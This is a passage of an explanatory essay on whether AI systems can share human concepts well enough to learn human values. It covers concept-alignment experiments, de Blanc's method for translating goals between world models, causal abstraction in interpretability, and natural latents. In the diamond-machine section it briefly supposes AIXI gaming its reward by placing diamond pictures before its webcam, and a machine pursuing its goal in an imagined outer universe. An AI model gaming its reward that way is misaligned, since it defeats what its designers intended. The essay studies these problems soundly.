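Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that nobody could learn such a concept. People learn "cruel" from a finite number of examples and then apply it to new cases. If the examples had no pattern in common, nothing about them would indicate which new cases count as cruel. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) reports a related objection, that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that predicates apply because of how things are. Tsu offers a limited defence of the shapeless view against it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's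 *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* also describes how moral judgments respond to descriptive facts. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong, then hears that it saved a life and thinks it right, then hears that many more people died as a result and thinks it wrong again.

The hospital room example supports their reply. If "yes" and "no" were assigned to the eight states at random, a learner couldn't use five labels to predict the other three. So if people agree on how to apply "cruel" to new cases, they must be picking up a pattern. But this doesn't show that the pattern can be described briefly in any vocabulary except ours. It may depend on human reactions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, makes this point using research on emotions. The end of a first love and the loss of a treasured possession have little in common physically, but both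 make people sad because people judge each to be a loss. An AI that modelled these judgments could find the pattern, but one that looked only at the events might not.

In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen questions whether this problem is specific to values. He notes that McDowell gives no positive argument for shapelessness and only argues that nothing rules it out. He adds that terms such as "pain" and "belief" may be just as shapeless in non-psychological terms. Money is a more familiar example. Coins, shells and entries in a bank's computer have almost nothing physical in common, yet children learn what money is. If Väyrynen is right, an AI might have trouble describing people in human terms before any question about values arises, but this would also be an ordinary problem that children routinely solve.

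### What happens when a learner has the wrong concepts?

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tests one kind of mismatch using inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a program observes someone's actions and infers which rewards would explain them. In its example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes her model of the city matches its own will infer that she prefers fast food.

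One experiment used mazes with two goals, one pink and one yellow. Blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue notches that a person could walk through. Simulated demonstrators either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. One program inferred only the demonstrator's rewards, while a second also inferred the demonstrator's construal, meaning the simplified version of the maze used to plan a route. The two programs did equally well when the demonstrator understood notches. They differed when the demonstrator preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and could reach pink in only one of three mazes. The rewards-only program then inferred with high confidence that the demonstrator preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred pink.

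A hundred people then watched the same routes. In the hard case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three cases. Their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the other program's. Each correlation rests on only four data points, so the 70% figure is more useful. It shows that most people allow for what another person doesn't know, but a substantial minority don't.

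Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a program can do if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ · R / (1 − γ)² · d

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count, R is the largest possible reward, and d is the largest difference between what actions really do and what the demonstrator expects them to do. With γ = 0.9, the gap can be up to 90Rd, so small errors about someone's concepts can have large effects when the future counts heavily. If someone mistakes an open door for a locked one, d is 2 and the bound is 180R, but no two plans in such a task can differ by more than 20R, so the formula gives no information about big errors. The evidence for those cases therefore comes from the simulation, in which the experimenters told the joint program in advance that notches were the feature people might miss.

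In this experiment, the program knew more about the maze than the person did, and it failed because it assumed the person knew the same things. Adding a model of the person's concepts fixed this, while the program kept using the true maze. This supports the weaker reading of "must". *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values, and *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also puts concepts before values.

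In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied a machine that judged similarity differently from people. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100, and other people rated how similar the actions were to each other. A simple learning agent chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds and received the moral rating of each choice, with some noise, as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

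The agent estimated the value of an action from the values of similar actions, using fixed similarities from one of 20 language models. Representational alignment here means the correlation between a model's similarities and the human ones, and it ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The agent did better when alignment was higher. On new actions, the correlation between alignment and the average moral rating of the agent's choices was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers measured alignment only on pairs of one old action and one new one. This makes sense, because the agent uses those similarities to apply old lessons to new cases, just as the second hospital machine used its variables to fill in the states that the nurse hadn't labelled.

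Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other ratings, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. Alignment helped on new actions for every rating except difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find difficult. They also gave the agent a deliberately useless measure of similarity, based on the length of each description. On new actions, this agent made about 438 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds, compared with about 18 for an agent that used human similarities. In separate simulations, an agent whose similarities were bad enough did worse than one that used none.

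These effects are large, but the study's design makes large effects more likely. People may use their moral judgment when they rate two thefts as similar, so the human similarities may already contain part of the answer. The agent also had to keep the similarities it started with, whereas a neural network can change its representations as it learns. The researchers also gave a version of the task to nine chat models that had already been trained extensively on human preferences. The correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, but most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, so alignment had little room to make a difference.

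More recent evidence suggests that such training can still spread in directions that a reader of the instructions wouldn't expect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models to follow one value at a time and measured how their behaviour changed on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its models. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations when they applied the two values predicted this better (0.45). A program rated the similarity of the descriptions, so this is not a comparison with human concepts, but it does mean developers can't tell from a value's wording which other values a model will group with it.

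### Are values really defined over a world model?

All of this assumes that human values are functions of human concepts. One objection is that people have no utility functions, and Sotala gives several reasons to believe this. In one experiment, three-year-olds chose between pointing to a tray with five treats and a tray with two, knowing they would get the tray they didn't point to. Many kept pointing to the tray with five. A utility function fitted to their choices would imply that they wanted fewer treats. Utility functions also leave out the reasons behind a preference. American law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A record of the old preference alone would not have shown that people would be willing to change it.

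Sotala suggests an alternative definition, in which human values are concepts that group together situations where people have received rewards, and that carry positive or negative feelings. As support, he cites a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. Its network represented screens similarly internally if they were about equally good for the player, even when they looked different. If human concepts form in a similar way, a machine with different rewards would group situations differently, which makes a mismatch more likely.

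The objection does count against the simple formula V(x) = U(c(x)), because the value of a thing can depend on the state of the animal as well as on the thing. Rats, for example, normally dislike very salty water but like it when their bodies are short of salt. However, the argument about expressibility doesn't depend on the formula. If even one of a person's conflicting motives responds to another person's pain, a model that records only the temperature can't represent that motive.

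Another objection is that people ultimately value feelings, such as feeling loved, safe or competent. On this view, the brain works out these feelings from fairly simple cues, starting with ones like a smile, and people use their beliefs about the world to get more of these feelings. This would explain why people's values usually survive when their picture of the world changes. For example, someone who learns that solid objects are mostly empty space doesn't feel any less loved.

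The felt-state view may be largely right about where values come from, but it is less accurate about what people want. A woman who hopes that her missing friend is happy would not usually settle for a comforting lie about him. Even if only feelings mattered, an AI would still need to represent them, and one that treated feeling loved and smiling as the same thing could not serve people's interest in feeling loved. The felt-state view therefore reduces the number of human concepts an AI needs, but those that remain, such as pain and feeling loved, are latent variables that nobody can observe directly in another person.

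## Can a goal be translated from one world model into another?

The hospital machine whose variables were temperature, light and "mismatch" had enough information to work out whether the patient was in pain, but it had no rule for translating its variables into the nurse's. De Blanc's 2011 paper proposes a procedure for finding such rules. He designed it for an agent that replaces its own world model, but it could in principle also connect a person's model to a machine's.

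### De Blanc's method

De Blanc works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed set of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. For each action x, a transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, have the same actions and observations, because these depend on the agent's body rather than on its model of the world.

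The programmers wrote the utility function U for O₀. To evaluate a state in O₁, the agent needs a map φ from new states to old ones, so that it can look up the old value. The map is stochastic, which means it can match a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new state s then gets the weighted average of their values:

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U(o)

The translation now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them perfectly, and if they have nearly the same structure, nearly perfectly. He therefore adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not exactly undo φ, and asks how well each model can simulate the other.

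The simulation translates a state in the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The answer should agree with the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold starting from the old model. The two models should also predict the same observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

De Blanc measures each disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation,

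D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) log₂(P(i) / Q(i))

This is zero when Q matches P exactly. If a coin is fair and the approximation gives heads a 90% chance, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If the approximation rules out something that can really happen, the divergence is infinite. De Blanc adds up the divergences for all states and actions, and chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

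(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms. That must be a slip, because it would multiply matrices whose shapes don't fit, and the paper's text describes the version above.)

### The corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is. It sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for φ by starting from random numbers and repeatedly making small improvements. Its runs got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten gave the translation below. The last three columns show how three goals translate. The first goal is de Blanc's own.

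| New cell | Old cell it matches | Goal: stand at the right end | Goal: stand in the second cell | Goal: the further right the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over intact. The goal of standing in the second cell becomes blurred, because the new middle cell gets a value of about 0.5. The agent knows where it is and how long the corridor is, so this number doesn't reflect uncertainty about either, though it looks like a probability. It is unsettled whether the middle cell counts as "the second cell", and averaging treats that question about meaning as a question of fact.

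Even the best φ simulates the middle of the corridor poorly. If the agent steps right from new cell 2, it arrives in new cell 3. The route through the old model translates new cell 2 into the old second cell, moves right to the old third cell, and translates that back into new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3 with probability 0.283. The prediction therefore skips a cell most of the time, an error of about 1.8 bits. De Blanc observes that translating there and back almost recovers the starting point. This holds for the ends of the corridor, but the middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

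The right-end goal survives because the agent can see the right end. But the programmers might have wanted the agent to stand three steps from the left wall, perhaps because a lamp hangs there. In the four-cell model, that goal has the same utility function as "stand at the right end", with a value of 1 for the fourth cell and 0 for the rest. In the five-cell corridor, the two goals require different cells, and de Blanc's method picks the right end without consulting anyone. He considers the fourth cell as an answer but thinks it is a little implausible. Given only the utility function, he is probably right, but a utility function on the old model can't show which goal the programmers meant.

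### Where structure runs out

Sometimes the criterion doesn't determine which translation to use. Suppose a museum owns a painting and a perfect copy, and a robot's model has two states, "original on the wall" and "copy on the wall". The two pictures look the same to the robot's camera, and it can leave the one on the wall alone or swap it for the other. Its goal is to have the original on the wall. The robot then gets a new model with two states, p and q, that behave exactly as the old two did. Matching p to the original and q to the copy produces no error, and neither does the reverse. In state p, the robot should leave the picture alone under the first translation and swap it under the second.

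This happens whenever two old states play interchangeable roles in the dynamics and the observations but differ in value, because de Blanc requires φ to ignore labels. The robot's history could distinguish them. If the robot was sure the original was on the wall just before it changed models, and its new model puts the world in state p, then p presumably corresponds to the original being on the wall. De Blanc's criterion ignores this history because it compares only transitions and observations. This omission matters for human values because people, like the woman on the train, care about some differences they can't detect.

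One critic of the paper doubted that the agent needs to construct φ, since the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how to translate the old one. Relativity, for example, came with a rule for combining velocities. This is a good point about theories that physicists write down, but a neural network that reorganises its internal representations produces no explanation of how the new ones relate to the old.

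The same critic worried more that the translated goal would ignore detail in the new model. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then discovers that the line has a hundred. If φ assigns each block of ten new positions to one old position, positions 90 to 99 all have the same value, and the agent has no reason to go past 90. A stochastic φ can smooth out such steps, as it did for the last goal in the table, but de Blanc's criterion doesn't reward smoothness for its own sake. The critic suggested giving the agent further preferences about the translation itself, such as for smooth, symmetrical or simple utility functions.

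Because U₁ is always an average of old values, no new state can be better than the best old one or worse than the worst. Learning about the world can change what people value more than this allows. In a blog post on what makes a good ontology, srconstantin argues that changing an ontology generally changes values too. For example, people who learn that there are other planets may come to prioritise space exploration, which they couldn't have wanted before. De Blanc's method can't add a new goal like this, though it can preserve an existing one.

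De Blanc says he hopes to start work on the problem rather than solve it. The method covers only models with a finite number of states, and the search becomes intractable when there are many. It doesn't handle new sensors or motors, continuous quantities, or models with time steps of different lengths. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, since a machine meant to serve those values might need to do the same.

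### A machine that makes diamonds

The corridor is so small that a programmer could correct the translation by hand. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky started, discusses a goal that seems precise but applies to the whole physical world: turn as much matter as possible into diamond, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power, so any remaining difficulty is in stating the goal.

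AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its reward signal, considers every computer program that might be producing its observations and favours simple ones that have predicted well. But a program that predicts a webcam's signal can work in any way. It may contain a detailed model of the world, with no indication of which part represents diamonds. The programmers can interpret only the program's output, because they know what a webcam signal is. Rewarding AIXI for webcam pictures of diamonds would only lead it to put pictures in front of the webcam.

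The article therefore restricts the machine to hypotheses that describe a universe built from classical atoms, with carbon as a basic type of object, so counting diamonds in any such universe is easy. But real carbon atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and quantum mechanics describes them better than classical physics does. A person who learned this would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and would go on counting diamonds as before. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and says nobody has a formula for it.

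The restricted machine can't take that step, because it can't consider a universe without basic atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where a gigantic computer simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and we can't predict what it would do to our universe in the process.

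De Blanc's agent adopts the better model and then has to work out what its goal means, while the diamond machine keeps its goal well defined by keeping a bad model. An outside observer couldn't tell the diamond machine from one that uses a quantum model but gives every quantum universe the same value, since neither has any reason to prefer one quantum outcome to another.

Hard-coding today's physics would only postpone the problem until the next discovery, and in practice it would probably arise much sooner. A realistic machine would describe an aeroplane in terms of wings when reasoning about flight, and in terms of atoms when reasoning about corrosion. It could also change how it represents diamonds without learning any new physics, just because it found a more efficient way.

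One possible remedy in the Arbital article is to make the machine state its hypotheses in a language of objects and causes, so that programmers could look for "whatever causes pictures of diamonds", or for something with carbon's characteristic structure. This would work only if the best hypothesis in that language had a recognisable category for diamond, a condition that Wentworth's natural latents are meant to make precise. If several categories fit, the article suggests asking the programmers rather than averaging over the candidates, as de Blanc's method would. But the machine would then also need a concept of "programmer" that survives the change of model.

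A commenter on the article thought this framing of the problem was an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that no serious proposal would have people write a definition of value into a fixed model of physics. An AI would instead learn what "programmer" refers to from its observations, and the same process could teach it again after its model of physics changed. This reply is convincing about hand-written definitions, and today's large networks do learn their concepts. But the hospital machine also learned its concept, from four dark rooms, and it learned the wrong one. The commenter also accepted that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

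### Differences in detail

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that translating goals between world models is a family of problems that vary greatly in difficulty. Many of them concern granularity, the level of detail at which a model describes something. Water is a collection of molecules at one level and a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms at a finer one. In the easy cases, terms in one theory are connected to terms in another by what philosophers of science call bridge laws. Heat is the standard example, because physicists can define temperature by the motion of molecules. A machine with the goal of keeping a room at twenty-one degrees could still apply that goal after learning molecular physics.

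Multiple realizability is a harder case, because one higher-level state can correspond to many quite different lower-level ones, as pain does in a human brain and a chimpanzee's. Pärnpuu argues that simple bridge laws fail here, since there is no single physical pattern to look for. A translation φ can still exist, because it can map any number of new states to the same old one, but finding it is difficult. A map fitted to human brains would give no guidance about an octopus unless it captured whatever makes all these states pain.

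Pärnpuu's hardest cases are theories whose concepts don't correspond at all, which philosophers call incommensurable. He follows Paul Feyerabend, who argued that Newton's concepts and Einstein's have no logical connection even where both theories explain the same motions of the planets. But the shared observations may be enough for a machine to translate between them. At everyday speeds the two theories make almost the same predictions, so by de Blanc's standard they are nearly isomorphic. The goal becomes harder to translate in conditions where the old theory was wrong. If a machine's goal is to maximise years of happiness, under relativity it must choose whose clock to use when a happy person travels close to the speed of light.

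A more detailed world model can also raise questions that the old goal didn't cover. Once the diamond machine's model includes neutrons, it will distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which has two more neutrons and is heavier but bonds the same way. Arbital compares the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon to whether a chimpanzee counts as a person, which people don't settle by looking up a definition. Fitting the old model to the new one won't answer such a question, and who should answer it is a separate issue.

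Small errors in translation may be worse than large ones. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who saw little danger if a change of model scrambled an AI's goal so badly that the AI could no longer influence it. He thought the most dangerous result was a goal that looked roughly the same but had a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to notice the change.

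### Does the translation survive interventions?

A translation can agree with every observation so far and still be wrong. The theory of causal abstraction offers a stricter test. In Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, a causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on the others. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the consequences follow. Suppose M_L is a detailed, low-level model and M_H a simpler, high-level one. A map τ translates low-level states into high-level states, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The requirement is that for every intervention i,

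τ(M_L(i)) = M_H(ω(i))

On the left, the intervention happens in the detailed model, and τ translates the result. On the right, ω translates the intervention first, and it then happens in the simple model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) says that these two ways of moving from the detailed model to the simple one must always lead to the same result.

The hospital room example shows why this is stricter than matching observations. Reading "mismatch" as pain fits everything the nurse labelled in the dark. But if a patient is in pain in a dark room and someone turns on the light, mismatch changes from "yes" to "no" in the machine's model, which translates as "comfortable". In the nurse's model, the patient is still in pain. The two routes disagree, so this single intervention is enough to show that the translation fails.

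If a translation passes the test, the AI can plan in its detailed model and arrive at the value that a person would have calculated in hers. If U is her utility function over her own model, then U(τ(M_L(i))) = U(M_H(ω(i))) for every intervention i the maps cover. De Blanc's method already requires something similar for the agent's actions, but causal abstraction extends the test to interventions on variables inside the model. It also doesn't require the simple model to reproduce the details of the complicated one.

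It also rejects translations that de Blanc's method accepts. No map makes the four-cell corridor an exact abstraction of the five-cell one. If new cell 1 matches the old first cell, then three steps to the right should take the agent to the old fourth cell, where it would see the right end, but in the real corridor it would still be one cell short. The translation fails because the old model was wrong about the corridor, not merely less detailed. But a person's model of the world is also wrong in places, so an exact test would reject most human concepts, and any practical version has to tolerate some error.

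A test that must hold "for every intervention" also depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level model records only each group's total. Changing the campaign's advertisements makes sense in both models, but changing the third voter's vote doesn't, because no intervention on the totals corresponds to it. An AI that could act in ways the human model can't represent would raise the same problem, as would asking Wentworth's premodern thinker to approve a change to a gene. But allowing too few interventions makes the test meaningless. Beckers and Halpern show that, under an earlier definition, two unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing.

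*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that agreement between the two routes doesn't show where in the detailed model a concept is. For that, Beckers and Halpern define constructive abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into separate clusters and assigns each cluster to one high-level variable. This comes close to a formal definition of identification. But it doesn't help with the museum's painting, because exchanging the labels "original" and "copy" doesn't change what follows from a swap, so both translations pass.

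### How easily can a map be fitted?

Researchers already use causal abstraction to look for human-readable algorithms in neural networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network with four inputs that checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two answers agree. To test whether part of the network stores the answer for the first pair, an experimenter runs the network on two different sets of inputs and copies that part's activity from one run into the other. If the part stores that answer, the output should change as it would if the same swap were made in the algorithm. The percentage of cases in which this happens is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

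In larger networks, a concept rarely has neurons of its own. Researchers therefore first apply an alignment map, which re-describes a layer's activity in new variables, and then do the copying in those variables. They usually train the map to maximise the accuracy. This raises an old worry from the philosophy of mind. Early theories held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's states, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was far too easy to satisfy.

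Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a modern version of the same point. If the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can still produce every possible output. Real networks seem to nearly meet both conditions.

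Their experiments are more striking than the theorem. In one, a language model read sentences in which two friends find something and one gives it away, and had to name the person who receives it. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested learned to do this. But with a sufficiently flexible map, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task to randomly initialised models of every size, with 100% accuracy. A random network hasn't learned any grammar, so the match must have come from the map. When the researchers allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the layer's activity but not bend it, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. A simple map that works is therefore much better evidence that a model has learned the algorithm than a complicated one.

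Even simple maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a thought experiment about a language model that correctly uses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. A linear map can then pick out a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying activity along that diagonal from a sentence about a woman into one about a man can change "is" to "are", as if the model used the plural for women. This happens because the idle neuron makes activity along the diagonal differ between the two sentences, and copying that difference also shifts activity along the verb direction.

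The researchers then found such "parasite features" in real networks, on a grammatical agreement task and a two-digit addition task, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the intervention test is necessary but not sufficient. The same could happen with values. If an AI had one direction that separates happy people from unhappy ones and an unrelated direction that controls which plan it recommends, a fitted map might combine the two and make it look as if the AI chooses plans for the sake of people's happiness.

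One defence is to fix the map in advance so that it isn't fitted to the test, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does in its work on simplifying networks by removing parts of them. This works when the researcher already knows which parts to compare, but nobody knows that for "happy". Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best approached through generalisation and prediction. For a concept such as pain, this would mean fitting the map on some patients and testing it on others, in rooms with the light on as well as off.

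## Would a capable AI arrive at human concepts on its own?

A simple map between two world models is better evidence than a complicated one, but it can exist only if the models already share many concepts. Wentworth expects such overlap to be common. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has short summaries that are very useful for prediction, and that many kinds of mind will find the same ones. If this is true of happiness and consent as well as trees, an AI would form much of the human ontology just by learning to predict its surroundings.

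### Why different minds might form the same concepts

A mouse running from a cat has no use for the exact movements of each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps their effects long before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and they would matter just as much to a dog chasing the cat or a person trying to get it into a carrier, although all three want different things.

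Wentworth describes such summaries as information that many separate parts of a system carry. For example, an observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average motion of the atoms there and their distance from the axle, but can't learn anything about the far side of the gear from the jitter of a single atom.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples as everyday evidence for shared concepts. A handful of examples could not single out one meaning from all the possible ones, so the babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. This is good evidence that humans converge on the same concepts, but much weaker evidence that machines would, because humans have similar brains.

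The hypothesis allows a mind to lack some concepts. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but quickly forms one after seeing some. This makes the hypothesis hard to test. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against it, quotes a summary in which "a wide variety of cognitive systems" should converge. Sceptics have asked what would count as evidence against such a claim, since its defenders can reply that any system without a given concept hasn't needed it yet, or isn't the kind of system they meant.

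### Two conditions for a natural latent

Natural latents are an attempt to say exactly which summaries should be shared. Take two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ is a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that once an observer knows Λ, neither part provides any further information about the other:

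P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that either part alone is nearly enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X₁ still needs to specify Λ, and ε is a small error.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and splits the flips into two halves. If the first half has 350 heads, the second will probably have about 350 too. But if we already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first half tells us nothing more about the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It also approximately meets the redundancy condition, because either half alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.02 (the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/500), is never more than 0.022). With only two flips, the bias would still meet the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition,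 because one flip reveals little about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend grouping many observations into a few large parts.

Even 500 flips can't determine every decimal place of the bias, so it can satisfy redundancy only if it is rounded. If all biases are equally likely and the bias is rounded to one of ten equal bands, stating the band takes 3.3 bits. By a rough calculation, either half of the flips leaves about 0.4 of those bits undetermined, mostly when the bias is near the edge of a band. The band doesn't quite satisfy mediation either. Even when the band is known, the halves share about 0.6 bits, because both contain information about where in the band the bias lies. Wider bands would improve redundancy but worsen mediation.

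Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common because the molecules move chaotically. Trees plausibly come close to this pattern. A leaf and a root carry the same DNA, so either one identifies the species. But they also share the effects of last summer's drought, so a latent that accounts for everything they have in common would have to include more than the species.

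### The theorem and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one reasoner can be sure that another's world model contains the information in her concept. Suppose a person's latent is L and an AI's is M. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the person and the AI divide the observations into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign them the same probabilities, and that L and M each satisfy mediation. The person can then guarantee that L is a function of M, whichever M the AI uses, if and only if L is a natural latent.

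The proof is short in the exact case. By redundancy, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal L, L is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if no uncertainty about L remains, so M must determine L.

The other direction uses the AI's freedom to choose M. X₁ itself is a permitted choice, since someone who knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. If L is a function of every permitted M, it must be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

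When the conditions hold only approximately, the result becomes

H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the number of bits the two parts still share once M is known, and ε_red is the redundancy error of L. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever side came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. Either batch nearly always reveals the median of the other, with an average of 0.058 bits left uncertain because of coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so ε_med is zero, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

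This result guarantees that an AI's model can express a human concept if the concept is a natural latent over some parts of the world and the AI explains those parts well. But it doesn't guarantee that we can identify the concept in the model, because the function from M to L may be extremely complicated. The proof allows an AI whose latent is just X₁, a raw list of 500 flips. That list determines the bias, but nothing in it is labelled "bias", and the AI need not have that concept.

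The two latents fully match only if M is also natural, in which case each is a function of the other. Wentworth and Lorell offer informal reasons to expect M to be natural. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so computing it helps a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that every part carries, so tracking it helps a system that must cope with losing any one input. These are sensible arguments about brains and neural networks, but they are not part of the theorem.

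The theorem also requires both reasoners to make the same predictions, but only about the two parts in question. This is fairly easy to meet for trees, but the theorem doesn't apply where people's predictions are wrong, as with ghosts.

### What critics wanted and what they got

In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's research. They found the general picture plausible but the mathematics incomplete. Several key claims had no proof, and the theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas real minds deal with finite systems. The definitions depended on how a theorist chose to divide the world into variables. The theory described what information an abstraction contains, but not how a mind would represent it. The critics were especially worried that no one had run major experiments to test a claim that Wentworth himself considered mostly empirical.

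Wentworth accepted much of this. He said he had run simple checks on networks trained on images of handwritten digits and was working on finite systems and representation. The 2025 theorem answers the complaint about infinite limits, because it applies to as few as two variables and has explicit error terms.

The choice of variables is still a problem. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them. One critic answered that physicists reasonably describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, even though the centre of mass isn't located in any one particle. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it assumes that both reasoners already agree on the parts.

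The theorem also doesn't determine how a machine represents the latent. Suppose two cameras in the hospital room each record whether the light is on and whether the patient is in pain. The natural latent over the two recordings is the pair (light, pain). But the pair (light, mismatch) carries the same information, so under the theorem it is the same latent. A machine that thought in terms of mismatch would satisfy every condition of the theorem and could still draw the wrong conclusion from the nurse's dark rooms.

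Another worry is that the theory is circular. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* noted that it tends to start from the conclusion that dogs are things and work backwards, whereas thermodynamics started from the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy. The worry is fair, but it would be weaker if researchers used the theory to find concepts they hadn't already chosen. Few people are in a position to try this. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

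### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) offers a way to choose between light-and-pain and light-and-mismatch. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, it is best to give the equations their own notebook, so that the clerk fetches only one copy when a visitor asks about both subjects.

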